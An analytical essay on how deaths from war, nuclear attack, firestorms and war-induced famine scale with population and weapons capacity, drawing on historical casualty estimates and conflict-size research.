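The largest weapon is 33 times as powerful as the smallest but kills only 5.6 times as many people. This is partly because the area a blast destroys grows with yield to the power 2/3, as McKinzie and colleagues explain, so a weapon 33 times as powerful destroys an area only about ten times as large. The rest of the difference arises because the larger blast areas reach into thinly populated outskirts. Doubling the yield from 50 to 100 kilotons adds 56 percent to the death toll, but doubling it from 250 to 500 adds only 20 percent.

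The same study models a strike by one 500-kiloton weapon on each of five smaller Iranian cities, with populations between 457,000 and 603,000. Between 91 and 96 percent of residents die in each city, because it is small enough for one weapon to cover. The toll is therefore almost proportional to the city's population, and b is close to 1. An attack on a whole country is different, because the attacker still has to decide how many cities to strike.

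Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, wanted to know how many warheads would deter the Soviet Union. McKinzie and colleagues reproduce his estimates of Soviet deaths from one-megaton warheads. The last column gives c for each doubling, calculated from the figures without new shelters.

| Warheads delivered | Deaths (millions) | Share of population | Deaths with nationwide fallout shelters (millions) | c |
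|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 17 | |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 32 | 0.88 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 51 | 0.56 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 74 | 0.47 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 95 | 0.33 |

Each additional warhead kills fewer people, mainly because the attacker strikes the largest cities first. Beyond about 850 warheads, the targets have fewer than 20,000 inhabitants. The attacker runs out of cities while many people are still alive, since half the population survives even 1,600 warheads.

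The death tolls in this table are less certain than the pattern of diminishing returns. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* gives later estimates from McNamara's department, in which 100 warheads kill 37 million people instead of 25 million. Both sets of figures imply a Soviet population of about 240 to 250 million, so population growth explains very little of the increase. But the later estimates also show diminishing returns, with the share killed rising from 15 to 21 percent when the number of warheads doubles.

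By the 1970s American planners had a formula for the share of a city's population that n weapons would kill. In a 1979 report that McKinzie and colleagues describe, the contractor Science Applications calculated it as 1 − Q^(n^s), where Q is the share that survives a single weapon. If s is 1, this is the formula for bombs falling at random on a city. The planners adjusted s to allow for uneven population density and for weapons whose effects overlap.

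McKinzie and colleagues also reversed McNamara's question and asked how many 475-kiloton weapons it would take to threaten a quarter of each country's population. It would take 11 for Canada, 51 for Russia, 124 for the United States and 368 for China. China had 45 times Canada's population, and threatening a quarter of it would take 33 times as many weapons. If b were 1 for nuclear attacks at any scale, 11 weapons would be enough to threaten a quarter of China's population too.

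Some forecasts leave out diminishing returns. *How many people would be killed as a direct result* (2019) estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would directly kill about 51 million people, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 75 million. For strikes on nuclear forces, it assumes deaths are proportional to the number of warheads (c = 1). This assumption is more reasonable for missile silos and air bases than for cities, because an attacker targeting missiles doesn't start with the bases that have the most people nearby.

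### What counts as capacity

To use c, a forecaster has to measure capacity, and explosive power is a poor measure of it. The Nagasaki bomb had a yield of about 21 kilotons and killed roughly 70,000 people, while the Hiroshima bomb, at about 15 kilotons, killed roughly 140,000. Toon and colleagues note that hills sheltered parts of Nagasaki, while Hiroshima was flat and dry and burned more fiercely.

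The gap is far wider between small and large arsenals. Fifty 15-kiloton bombs on the densest parts of the United States would kill about 4.1 million people, or 5,400 per kiloton. Toon and colleagues compare this with an earlier estimate that a full-scale attack of 1,400 megatons would kill 50 to 100 million people, or 36 to 71 per kiloton. The small bombs kill about 100 times as many people per kiloton. This is because attackers with large arsenals assign several weapons to one target and aim many at silos and submarines far from cities, and much of a megaton weapon's force falls on sparsely populated suburbs.

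The choice of targets can affect the death toll more than the number of warheads. Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986), in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*, estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads on the centres of American cities could kill up to 56 million people, while nearly 3,000 warheads on American nuclear forces would kill between 13 and 34 million. These figures cover direct deaths and exclude any famine caused by smoke in the atmosphere. The toll depends on how much populated area an attacker can make lethal, which the number of warheads doesn't measure.

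### Shells and drones in Ukraine

Capacity is also hard to measure in the war Russia has fought in Ukraine since 2022. Zayakin (2026), in *Explosive growth*, analysed freight shipments and found that Russia produces three times as many explosives as before the war, but still imports ammunition from North Korea. Meanwhile, Russian artillery fires 10,000 to 15,000 shells a day, down from 40,000 to 60,000 at the wartime peak, according to Smart (2026) in *Russia Stockpiles NEW HOWITZERS Near Finland as Frontline Guns Fail*.

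Barrel wear helps explain how both can be true. A 152-millimetre barrel lasts roughly 1,500 to 2,500 shots, so today's rate of fire wears out 4 to 10 barrels a day, and the peak rate would wear out 16 to 40. Factories can't replace them that fast, and fewer than 40 percent of the artillery pieces that Russia had in storage from Soviet times remain. K is set by whichever of shells, barrels or crews runs out first, and *Russia's munitions race will be decided by the slowest layer* (Cazalet, 2026) makes the same point about Russian industry in general. A forecaster who used explosives output alone would have missed the fall in shellfire.

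The rate of production limits attacks with long-range weapons. Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that Russia makes about 110 ballistic missiles and 10,000 drones a month (NV, *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*, 2026). Citing the same agency, Katola (2026) reports in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* that production keeps up with use. The agency belongs to one side in the war, but if it is right, Russia can't fire many more missiles for long unless it also makes more.

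Supplies have also affected the fighting on the Ukrainian side. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine Solved Its Artillery Problem*, writes that in 2024 artillery was still the biggest killer on both sides and Russia fired several times as many shells as Ukraine. He considers that gap the main reason Ukraine couldn't hold its positions in the east. Ukraine now gets the million or so shells it needs each year, half of them from its own factories, and Russian advances are down by two-thirds from 2024.

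These figures describe weapons and territory, so they can't provide a value for c. Deaths did not necessarily fall by 75 percent along with Russian shellfire, because drones now cause some of the deaths that shells caused before. The figures do support a low b, because Russia is short of barrels, explosives and missiles, and a larger Ukrainian population would not ease those shortages.

### Defence, shelter and evacuation

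One objection is that a larger population can protect itself better because it can pay for more air defences and shelters. As with hospitals in an epidemic, this changes b only if protection per person varies with population size.

Air defence can make the number of missiles that get through grow faster than the number fired. Suppose a city has 100 interceptors that never miss. If an attacker fires 120 missiles, 20 get through. If the attacker fires 240, 140 get through, which is seven times as many, so the exponent c is about 2.8. Katola reports that Ukrainian intelligence sees Russia's order for more than 100,000 drones this year as an attempt to exhaust Ukraine's air defences in this way. Shumlianskyi (2026) reports in *How many more missiles does Russia have* that Russia fired at least 1,858 missiles between January and late August 2026, and turned increasingly to ballistic missiles after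 Ukraine shot down many of its cruise missiles.

If the city doubles its population and its interceptors, it intercepts all 120 missiles and the toll drops to zero. Deaths would then fall as population grows, so b would be negative. But a country often grows by adding cities, and interceptors in one city can't protect another. An attacker who fires all 120 missiles at one of two equally defended cities still gets 20 through, so b is 0.

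Shelters lower the toll without necessarily changing b. In McNamara's estimates, a nationwide shelter programme cuts deaths by 32 percent when 100 warheads strike and by 19 percent when 1,600 do. Toon and colleagues cite American government studies of a full-scale attack whose casualty estimates range from 20 to 160 million, largely because the studies make different assumptions about shelter and evacuation.

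When a city grows denser, b may be less than 1 if the new buildings protect people better from blast. McKinzie and colleagues estimate that 192 warheads exploding in the air over western Russia would kill 35 million people according to a standard blast model, but 17.6 million if everyone were inside reinforced concrete buildings. A city that doubles its density by replacing wooden houses with concrete towers may therefore have far fewer than twice as many deaths. Fires could cancel that advantage, since the highest estimate for the same attack, 54 million, comes from a model of mass fires.

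Evacuation lowers the density of people under the weapons. If half the residents of the city in the first example leave before the 20 weapons land, the toll falls from 181,000 to about 91,000. Over months, millions of people can leave. *Producing population-level estimates of internal displacement in Ukraine* (2025) estimates from mobile phone data that more than 5 million people had left their home regions for other parts of the country by April 2022, and about 10 million by that summer. A nuclear attack might give only hours of warning, and Toon and colleagues note that nobody has ever succeeded in urgently evacuating a megacity. Larger cities presumably take longer to empty, which would raise b.

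An attacker can also target the evacuees. The 1979 Science Applications report argued that if the United States meant to kill a given share of the Soviet population, it should find and target the people who had left the cities. But the report also acknowledged that evacuees would be spread over a much larger area, and that warheads aimed at them could not be used against the factories and cities on the original target list.

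## Why war deaths still rise with population

A larger population doesn't give a country's enemies more warheads, so population often has little direct effect on a war's death toll. Yet in the largest wars, more populous countries have tended to lose more people. One reason is that larger societies field larger armies and make more weapons. The capacity to kill then depends on the size of the population that supplies the war, which may not be the population attacked.

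Call the supplying population P, and suppose capacity rises as P to some power m. The toll is then proportional to

N^b × P^(m × c)

Suppose again that country A bombs country B, this time with b = 0, c = 1 and m = 0.86. If A's population doubles, A's capacity and B's losses both rise by 82 percent, whether or not B's population also doubles. If both populations double, a researcher who knew only B's population and deaths would find an exponent of 0.86, even though b is 0.

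A war's suppliers may live in a third country. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) puts battle deaths in Afghanistan at around 30,000 a year before 1990, when the Soviet Union supported the government and the United States armed the rebels. After Soviet forces left and the war lost much of its foreign support, the figure fell to around 5,000 a year, although Afghanistan's population had not shrunk in the same proportion.

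### Armies and their casualties

The value of 0.86 comes from Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017), in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*. They compared societies ranging from small groups of foragers and farmers to modern states and fitted a power law to each of several relationships.

| Relationship | Cases | Exponent | 95 percent interval | Effect of a tenfold increase |
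|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army size and population | 295 societies | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.93 | 7.2 times as many fighters |
| Deaths in a conflict and number of fighters | 430 conflicts | 1.18 | 1.12 to 1.25 | 15 times as many deaths |
| National deaths and national population, both world wars | 65 | 0.82 | 0.61 to 1.03 | 6.6 times as many deaths |
| First World War only | 20 | 0.62 | 0.14 to 1.15 | 4.2 times as many deaths |
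| Second World War only | 45 | 0.89 | 0.65 to 1.12 | 7.8 times as many deaths |
| Smaller American and British wars | 47 | −0.31 | −1.32 to 0.71 | no detectable effect |

Small societies can call on a large share of their adults, who go back to farming or herding when the fighting stops. A state has to train, feed and house its soldiers all year, which limits how many it can keep. But the exponent of 0.86 probably exaggerates this difference, because the data on small societies come from times of war and many of the states were at peace. Within each group, the exponent is 0.96, so among similar societies, armies grow almost in proportion to population.

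Deaths rose faster than the number of fighters, which Oka and colleagues did not expect. They had assumed that large armies would have a larger share of cooks, clerks and drivers, and therefore fewer deaths per head. Their preferred explanation is that the tolls include civilians, who die in large numbers when a war destroys the services a complex society depends on. The Biafran war in Nigeria involved about 150,000 fighters and killed around a million people, of whom only 50,000 to 75,000 were combatants.

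Soldiers are targets as well as a means of killing, so a war with twice as many of them has both a larger K and a larger N. For this reason, 1.18 shouldn't be read as the capacity exponent c. In Lanchester's model of aimed fire, two armies that both double in size lose soldiers twice as fast, even though b is 0. In the world wars, a country with more people sent more soldiers to the front, where the enemy could shoot them, and it may also have attracted larger enemy forces, so the exponent of 0.82 for those wars doesn't measure b.

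### Total wars and limited wars

Population affected death tolls in the world wars but had no detectable effect in the smaller American and British wars. A plausible explanation is that population limits the size of an army only in a total war, when a government drafts nearly everyone it can equip and spare from other work. In a limited war, the government sends as many soldiers as it thinks the task needs.

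Oka and colleagues set army size equal to 0.1 × population^X and calculate the index X for each country and year. For most of the nineteenth century, X for the United States was no higher than 0.7. In the First World War it reached 0.96. In a country of 100 million people, raising X from 0.7 to 0.96 increases the army from about 40,000 to about 4.8 million, a 120-fold increase in capacity with no change in population.

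They also describe a state with ten million people and an army of 50,000 that sends 5,000 soldiers on a peacekeeping mission. If the state had twenty million people, its army might be twice as large, but the mission might still need only 5,000 soldiers. Deaths would then depend on the size of the mission.

The result for smaller wars is weak evidence, though. Its interval runs from 60 percent fewer deaths to 64 percent more when population doubles, which is wide enough to include a moderate effect. And because the data cover only two countries, much of the variation in population must come from when the wars happened. Improvements in weapons and medicine over time could therefore have hidden an effect of population or created the appearance of one.

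### Chimpanzees, small societies and states

In a 2017 study that the blog Vridar (2019) quotes at length, the anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt compared annual war deaths in 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 human societies without a state, and the countries that fought in the world wars (19 in the first and 22 in the second). In the human groups, larger populations lost more people but a smaller share of their members. Among chimpanzees, the number killed by outsiders was unrelated to community size.

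The chimpanzee result is consistent with b = 0, but a larger community also has more defenders. According to Scientific American's *Why Chimpanzees Kill*, the number of males determines a community's fighting strength, and killing seems to depend on the balance of power between neighbours. Extra members may therefore both add potential victims and deter attackers. With only 11 communities, a weak relationship may also have gone undetected.

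Falk and Hildebolt were mainly arguing against Steven Pinker, who had used the high share of war deaths in small societies as evidence that states made people less violent. They reply that small groups are more vulnerable. A raid that kills five people kills a tenth of a band of 50 but only a tiny share of a city. They conclude that people in small societies and states are about equally violent, because war deaths rise with population in nearly the same way in both.

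The Scientific American article *Steven Pinker* reports that deaths in larger societies rise by more than population growth would predict. It also reports that the share of people killed falls. If the share does fall, the first claim must be wrong, because deaths are then growing more slowly than population, with an exponent below 1.

Pinker called Falk and Hildebolt's study "mindless curve-fitting". He pointed out that the Soviet Union suffered far more deaths than India in the Second World War, which had more to do with Hitler's decision to invade the Soviet Union than with either country's population. He also said that deaths in the First World War seemed to fall as population rose in the study's own figures.

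The comparison with India is a good objection to treating these exponents as causal. Most Indians were far from the fighting, so India's total population was a poor measure of the population exposed to it. The trend can still hold on average despite large exceptions. In Oka and colleagues' data for both world wars, population accounts for about half of the variation in national deaths, measured on a logarithmic scale. Geography, alliances and strategy have to explain the other half, and they also explain some of the half attributed to population if large countries were more likely to be near the fighting.

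### Two centuries of population growth

*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) examined 570 wars between 1816 and 2007 and found no increase in their severity, although the world's population grew from about one billion to about 6.5 billion. If larger countries lose more people in major wars, one might have expected that growth to make wars deadlier.

Whether wars became smaller depends on whether their size is measured in deaths or in deaths relative to world population. For each possible dividing year, van Weezel estimated the probability that large wars made up a smaller share of all wars after that year than before it. With recorded battle deaths, this probability, averaged over different sizes of war, never rose above 0.37. With deaths divided by world population, it passed 0.66 in 1940 and stayed above that level. The second result partly reflects the growth of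 world population. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, objects that dividing by world population amounts to assuming that doubling Canada's population would increase the violence of a war in Yemen.

Clauset studied 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths became less frequent, beginning once every 6.2 years up to 1939 and once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. If population growth had raised every toll with an exponent of 0.82, the value for the world wars, large wars would have become more frequent. A population 6.5 times as large would make each war 4.6 times as deadly. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, war sizes follow a power law, with the probability that a war kills more than x people falling as x^(−0.53), so about 2.3 times as many wars would pass any given large size.

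Even that decline could be chance. When Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of a large war never changed, most of them contained a quiet period at least as long. The pattern since 1940 would have to continue for about another century before anyone could confidently rule out chance. Clauset calls it "a profound mystery" that the sizes and frequencies of wars have stayed stable through two centuries of social and technical change.

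The disagreement between the historical record and the comparisons between countries is easier to explain. Countries in the same world war fought with broadly similar technology, whereas countries in wars two centuries apart did not. Most wars in the historical record were limited, and population seems to matter less in limited wars. The number of states has also increased, so the average country's population hasn't grown as fast as the world's. And the historical record counts battle deaths, while the national tolls for the world wars include civilians.

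This makes b very hard to infer from history. Suppose the typical toll stayed the same while population rose 6.5 times. In the formula with two exponents, that gives

1 = 6.5^b × (K₁/K₀)^c

If capacity also stayed the same, b must be 0. If c = 1 and capacity rose tenfold, b must be about −1.2, which means that doubling the population alone would cut the toll by more than half. If c = 1 and b = 0.5, capacity must have fallen by about 60 percent. The record of tolls and populations is equally consistent with all three cases.

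Independent measurements of capacity would help, but technology has both raised and lowered it. Van Weezel notes that armies grew from 1859 as railways made it easier to mobilise and supply them, and shrank after 1970 as guided missiles improved. A smaller army with missiles may still kill more people. Better battlefield medicine has also reduced the share of wounded soldiers who die. Since all of these changed while population grew, it is easy to mistake the effect of one for that of another in a statistical model.

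### Cities attacked in the same years

Comparing places over the same period avoids some of these problems. Prieto-Curiel and Menezes (2024), in *Geographical isolation as a driver of political violence in African cities*, counted deaths from political violence within 20 kilometres of the centres of about 2,100 African cities between 2000 and 2022. Deaths rose with city population to the power 0.49, and deaths from violence against civilians rose with it to the power 0.34. A city with ten times the population therefore had about three times as many deaths overall and about twice as many from attacks on civilians.

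These figures may be closer to b than the ones for countries at war, because an armed group that attacks a city doesn't necessarily draw its fighters from that city. But the figures still reflect differences in protection as well as in the number of potential victims. Cities with no more than two highway connections had 3.9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, compared with 0.7 in cities with six or more. Isolated cities tend to be small, and government forces have more trouble reaching them. If small cities had the same protection as large ones, they would probably have fewer deaths, which would raise the exponent.

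The exponents have also fallen over time. For events from 2020 to 2022, they were 0.19 for all deaths and 0.03 for violence against civilians, so a city's size had almost no relation to the number of civilians killed in such attacks. Prieto-Curiel and Menezes think this is because violence has moved away from the larger cities. An exponent that changes this much within twenty years can't be a fixed property of political violence.

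### Does war spread like an epidemic?

War appears to be capacity-limited harm, with a limit that sometimes grows with population. Killing can also lead to more killing, through revenge, recruitment and the entry of new countries. If most large wars grow this way, war is also partly self-propagating.

Clauset and colleagues studied how wars escalate, using annual battle deaths in 299 civil wars and 22 wars involving states between 1946 and 2008. They divided each year's deaths by the previous year's to get an escalation factor, so a factor of 2 means that deaths doubled. If a war kills 1,000 people in its first year and deaths double every year, it kills 15,000 in four years, compared with 4,000 if annual deaths stay constant.

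In each additional year of fighting, a war had about a 10 percent risk of roughly doubling in intensity and a 1 percent risk of growing about tenfold or more. Decreases of the same size were about as likely. Clauset and colleagues simulated civil wars by drawing a starting intensity, a duration and a series of escalation factors from the data. The sizes of the simulated wars closely matched those of real ones. Without escalation, the simulation produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths.

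The escalation factor resembles the reproduction number of a disease, since both describe how one round of harm leads to the next. But an epidemic with an R0 above 1 tends to grow until it runs short of susceptible people, whereas a war is about as likely to shrink as to grow. The rule for escalation also doesn't include population. Population can affect the death toll through the first year's deaths, but Clauset and colleagues found that these correlate poorly with a country's population. Both the largest and the smallest civil wars tend to occur in the largest countries.

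They forecast the tolls of imaginary civil wars, assuming that first-year deaths rise in proportion to population (b = 1). The most likely toll was around 50,000 battle deaths in China or India and around 10,000 in the United States or Nigeria. But in each country, most simulated tolls ranged from 1,000 to a million, so even a forecaster who knew b exactly would have little idea how large a particular civil war would become.

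Civil wars with more than about 500 battle deaths a year tend to become less intense, but wars between states show no such tendency. Clauset and colleagues suggest that a civil war may be limited by the country's population, or by what rebels can recruit and pay for. Recruitment and money seem the likelier limits, because 500 deaths a year is a small share of most countries' populations. A war between states can draw in more states, as happened through alliances in 1914. Each state that joins adds to both the population that supplies the war and the population exposed to it.

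The evidence for wars between states is more limited because only 18 of them lasted long enough to provide escalation factors. Clauset and colleagues therefore used the factors from civil wars, multiplied the starting intensity by 20, and applied two factors per year. The model matches two centuries of war sizes well, but only after these adjustments.

Conflict also spreads from place to place. *A scaling theory of armed conflict avalanches* (Lee, Daniels and colleagues, 2020) groups battles in Africa into clusters by linking those within about 140 kilometres and 128 days of each other. In the paper's model, conflict starts at one site and spreads to others along transport and social networks. Fighting then continues at each site at a declining rate, and sites reached late have less of it.

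The model adds new sites at a constant rate, whereas an epidemic's early growth accelerates. Deaths in the African clusters still rise faster than duration (to the power 2.5), so a conflict lasting twice as long kills nearly six times as many people. This is partly because more intense conflicts also last longer. The largest clusters often stop at coastlines and national borders, and Lee and colleagues note that conflict density is not simply proportional to population density. The closeness of two battles also doesn't prove that one caused the other, since a weak government could lead to fighting in several neighbouring places independently.

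### Could a war grow until most people were dead?

If a war between states is as likely to escalate when it is large as when it is small, perhaps nothing stops it before most people are dead. The researchers Vasco Grilo and Stephen Clare disagree about this in *Can a war cause human extinction? Once again, not on priors*. Clare extended a power law that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller had fitted to deaths per war to cover the whole world population. This gave an annual probability of extinction through war of about 0.0124 percent, or one in 8,000. Grilo fitted 111 types of curve to the share of the world's population killed in war each year, and his median estimate was about one in 16 trillion.

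Clare and Grilo use different units, and choosing between deaths and shares is like choosing between b = 0 and b = 1. The choice of units hardly affects the result. When Grilo fitted a power law to annual shares, the probability was 0.0122 percent, almost the same as Clare's. Nearly all of their disagreement comes from the choice of curve and from how to combine the results of different curves. Grilo notes that one curve with a risk of 0.0219 percent would raise the mean of 34 estimates to about one in 155,000, even if the other 33 were close to zero.

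Clare accepts that his estimate was too high but thinks Grilo's is far too low. He points out that about a third of the data come from before 1900, when a war across several continents was hardly possible, and that weapons have changed since. He also doubts any starting probability so small that almost no evidence could raise it to a sensible level. Grilo answers that the figure describes only what past war deaths imply and isn't a best guess about the future. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024) repeated the analysis with conflicts from 1400 to 2000.

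Grilo is right that the power law must fail at some death toll, because it gives a positive probability to wars that kill more people than exist. But past wars don't show whether it fails at 100 million deaths or at eight billion. The largest in Clauset's data, the Second World War, had 16.6 million battle deaths, and a war that killed eight billion people would be about 480 times as large.

A war's capacity to kill depends on the population, which gives some reason to expect that capacity to fail early. A war that relies on new soldiers and shells kills the people who supply them. If half of those people die and production falls in proportion, the war can do only half as much harm in the following year. Weapons that already exist are an exception, since nobody has to survive to build them. Clare points to the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world's arsenals. Grilo replies that the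 area nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89 percent since its peak in 1962.

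## Catastrophes that combine both patterns or follow neither

The area nuclear weapons destroy is a good measure of their capacity to kill only if the harm stops at the edge of that area. Fires can spread the harm further, and their smoke could ruin harvests on other continents. An attack whose harm is at first capacity-limited can therefore cause later deaths that depend on population in a different way. Other catastrophes fit neither pattern from the start, because one cause reaches everybody at once or because the killers stop once they have killed their intended victims.

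### Firestorms

In July 1943 British bombers attacked Hamburg twice within four nights, dropping almost the same weight of bombs each time. The first raid killed more than 1,500 people, according to *Operation Gomorrah is launched*. The National WWII Museum's *Operation Gomorrah* gives an estimate of about 40,000 deaths for the second. Figures in *Perdition* (2016) show that the lighter of two American raids on Tokyo in 1945 was by far the deadlier.

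| Raid | Tons of bombs | Deaths | Deaths per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, 24–25 July 1943 | 2,284 | 1,500 | 0.7 |
| Hamburg, 27–28 July 1943 | 2,326 | 40,000 | 17 |
| Tokyo, 10 March 1945 | 1,665 | 100,000 | 60 |
| Tokyo, 13–14 April 1945 | 2,120 | 2,459 | 1.2 |

The second Hamburg raid started a firestorm, in which many separate fires merge into one. German History in Documents and Images' *The Police President of Hamburg Reports on the Hamburg Firestorm* (1943) describes how hot air rose over the burning districts and sucked in fresh air from every side, creating a wind that fed the flames. The fire that the bombs had started therefore helped to drive its own growth.

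In an ordinary raid, a fire often stayed in the building where it started. The National Security Resources Board's *Fire Effects of Bombing Attacks* (1950), a US government study, estimates that a ten-foot gap between brick buildings had about a 50 percent chance of stopping a fire, and a fire wall rising above the roof about a 90 percent chance. Neither stopped the fire in a firestorm. Even so, the study attributes only about 30 percent of the damaged buildings to fire that spread from elsewhere. In the terms used for epidemics, each burning building set fire to about 0.3 others, so spread made the number of burnt buildings about 1.4 times as large.

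That can't explain a toll 27 times as high. The share of people who died must have risen much more than the number of buildings that burned. Carbon monoxide filled the shelters that had protected people from bombs, and flames blocked the streets before people knew they had to leave.

The two raids differed mainly in where the bombs fell. In the first, fewer than half of the bombers hit within three miles of the city centre. In the second, about three quarters of the bomb loads landed on two square miles of working-class housing, during a hot, dry spell. The National Security Resources Board estimated that within 20 minutes, two thirds of the buildings across 4.5 square miles were on fire. The police president also blamed the narrow streets and the large blocks of flats with enclosed courtyards.

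Nobody could produce these conditions reliably. The physicist Freeman Dyson, a wartime analyst at the headquarters of the British bomber force, recalls in *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006) that every attack on a city was meant to start a firestorm. He counts only two successes in Germany, at Hamburg and Dresden, while the National Security Resources Board adds Kassel and Darmstadt. Dyson thinks a firestorm probably needed many old buildings close together, a high density of incendiary bombs and an unstable atmosphere.

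This makes past raids a poor guide to future ones. Suppose one raid in twenty starts a firestorm and kills 27 times as many people as each of the others. That raid causes almost 60 percent of the deaths. A forecaster who had seen only the nineteen ordinary raids would estimate the average toll at less than half its true value.

A threshold also makes b unstable. If a city doubles its population by spreading out, the extra buildings don't help a fire grow, and b is close to 0, as it is for other bombs. But if the city doubles within the same boundaries, and the extra buildings are just enough to turn a raid like Hamburg's first into one like its second, deaths rise 27-fold and b is about 4.7. Similarly, c would be very high if a few more bombs carried a raid over the threshold.

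Building material matters as well as density. In the centres of German cities, roofs covered about 40 percent of the ground, and masonry walls separated the buildings. Tokyo had 22.5 square miles of housing where roofs covered 46 percent of the ground, and most houses were flimsy and wooden. American planners knew this, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history, mentions tests on model districts of typical Japanese construction. In March 1945, gale-force winds drove the Tokyo fire across 15.8 square miles. Even that fire killed no more than 7 percent of the 1.5 million people in the target area, according to *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (Wellerstein, 2014).

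The April raid on Tokyo burned 11.4 square miles and left about 640,000 people homeless, compared with a million in March, but it killed only a fortieth as many people. About 260 people lost their homes for each person who died, compared with about ten in March. Between the raids, some 820,000 people had left by train, and the authorities had torn down 143,000 buildings to make firebreaks. Those who remained knew what a firestorm could do, and many fled to woods, cemeteries and land that had already burned. *Perdition* doesn't say how much each of these changes contributed to the lower death toll, and the weather differed too.

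The third large British raid on Hamburg killed only about 1,000 people, although the National WWII Museum reports that it caused another firestorm. About two thirds of the population had already fled.

### Deaths from hunger and disease in war

Weapons also kill indirectly, by bringing soldiers together in camps where disease spreads and by cutting civilians off from food and medicine. In the American Civil War, the Union army lost about 110,000 men to battle and about 225,000 to disease. Suppose the Union had put twice as many men in the field against the same Confederate army. If the Confederates aimed their fire and had no more rifles than before, they would still have killed about 110,000. But if disease killed the same share of a larger army, it would have killed about 450,000. Total deaths from the two causes would have risen from 335,000 to 560,000, which corresponds to an overall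 exponent of 0.74. (A Union army of that size would probably have won sooner, which is a separate effect.)

To rescale such a war, a forecaster has to treat each cause of death separately and add up the results:

D₁ = sum over causes of Dᵢ × (N₁/N₀)^bᵢ × (K₁/K₀)^cᵢ

Here Dᵢ is the number of people killed by cause i in the original event, and bᵢ and cᵢ are the exponents for that cause. Suppose a war kills 3 million people with weapons (b = 0) and 7 million through hunger and disease (b = 1). In a population ten times as large, with capacity fixed, weapons still kill 3 million, but hunger and disease kill 70 million. The total is 73 million, or 7.3 times the original toll. Since 10^0.86 is about 7.3, the overall exponent is about 0.86.

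| Population | Weapon deaths (millions) | Hunger and disease (millions) | Total (millions) | Overall exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 3 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 0.43 |
| Original | 3 | 7 | 10 | |
| Double | 3 | 14 | 17 | 0.77 |
| Ten times | 3 | 70 | 73 | 0.86 |
| A hundred times | 3 | 700 | 703 | 0.92 |

For very small changes in population, the overall exponent is the average of the causes' exponents, weighted by their shares of the deaths, which is 0.7 for this war. The exponent rises towards 1 as the population grows, because hunger and disease cause a growing share of the deaths. A forecaster who used the 0.86 from the comparison with the larger population to estimate the toll in a population a tenth of the original size would predict about 1.4 million deaths instead of 3.7 million.

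An exponent below 1 is therefore not enough to determine how people died. Oka and colleagues' exponent for army size is also 0.86, so a war fought only with weapons could give the same figure with b = 0. Records of the causes of death are more useful for separating the two explanations than data on war size. Data on very large and very small wars could in principle separate them, because the exponent of the mixed war changes with size and the other stays constant, but the tolls of wars vary so much for other reasons that the change would be hard to see.

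Even with those records, a forecaster must still decide whether b is 1 for hunger and disease. It may be 1 in a siege or a blockade. When Nigeria blockaded Biafra in the late 1960s, nearly everyone inside depended on the same few routes for food, so a larger population would have had more people going hungry. But suppose an army drives 200,000 people from their homes and some of them die of cholera in camps. If the country had ten times as many people and the army were no larger, the army might still displace only 200,000, and the number of cholera deaths might not change. If all the indirect deaths in the worked example were like these cholera deaths, the toll in the larger population would be 10 million instead of 73 million.

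### Harm from a common exposure

The Biafran blockade was a *common-exposure harm*, in which one source reaches everyone who depends on or is exposed to the same thing. Its victims did not have to infect or attack one another. A faulty update to software that many hospitals share could cause harm in the same way, and so can a volcanic eruption. Tambora, in Indonesia, erupted in 1815 and spread a haze through the upper atmosphere that cooled the climate and caused crops to fail as far away as New England.

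If the exposure gives each person the same probability p of dying, the toll is p × N, and b = 1. A typical epidemic has the same exponent, but there each person's risk depends on how many others are ill. With a common exposure, avoiding other people doesn't protect anyone, and one person's death or recovery doesn't change another's risk.

After a nuclear war, soot from burning cities would heat the upper atmosphere and damage the ozone layer, letting through more ultraviolet radiation. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) applies relationships between radiation dose and skin cancer to the world's population in 2000. For a war between India and Pakistan that produces 5 million tonnes of soot, it estimates 5,300 to 9,800 extra deaths from skin cancer within 10 to 15 years, and up to 75,000 over the following century. Each person's dose doesn't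 depend on the size of the population, so with about a third more people alive today than in 2000, the higher figure becomes about 100,000 if the mix of skin types is the same. The calculation doesn't account for people who would already have died in the war or from hunger.

Hunger would kill far more people. Estimates from 2022 combine models of climate, crops and fisheries for wars that produce different amounts of soot. They give the number of people who would have no food by the end of the second year if countries stopped trading food, used half of their livestock grain to feed people, and gave everyone they could feed just enough to survive.

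| Soot (millions of tonnes) | Weapons on urban targets | People without food (millions) | Share of 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 255 | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 926 | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 1,426 | 21% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 2,081 | 31% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 2,512 | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 5,341 | 80% |

The first five cases are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war that includes the United States and Russia. In each case, hunger threatens 9 to 18 times as many people as the bombs kill directly. If soot is the measure of capacity, c is about 0.9 over the whole range, but only 0.65 between the two largest amounts, because most people are already without food. Once smoke is thick enough, adding more may also have less effect on sunlight, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental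 Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress.

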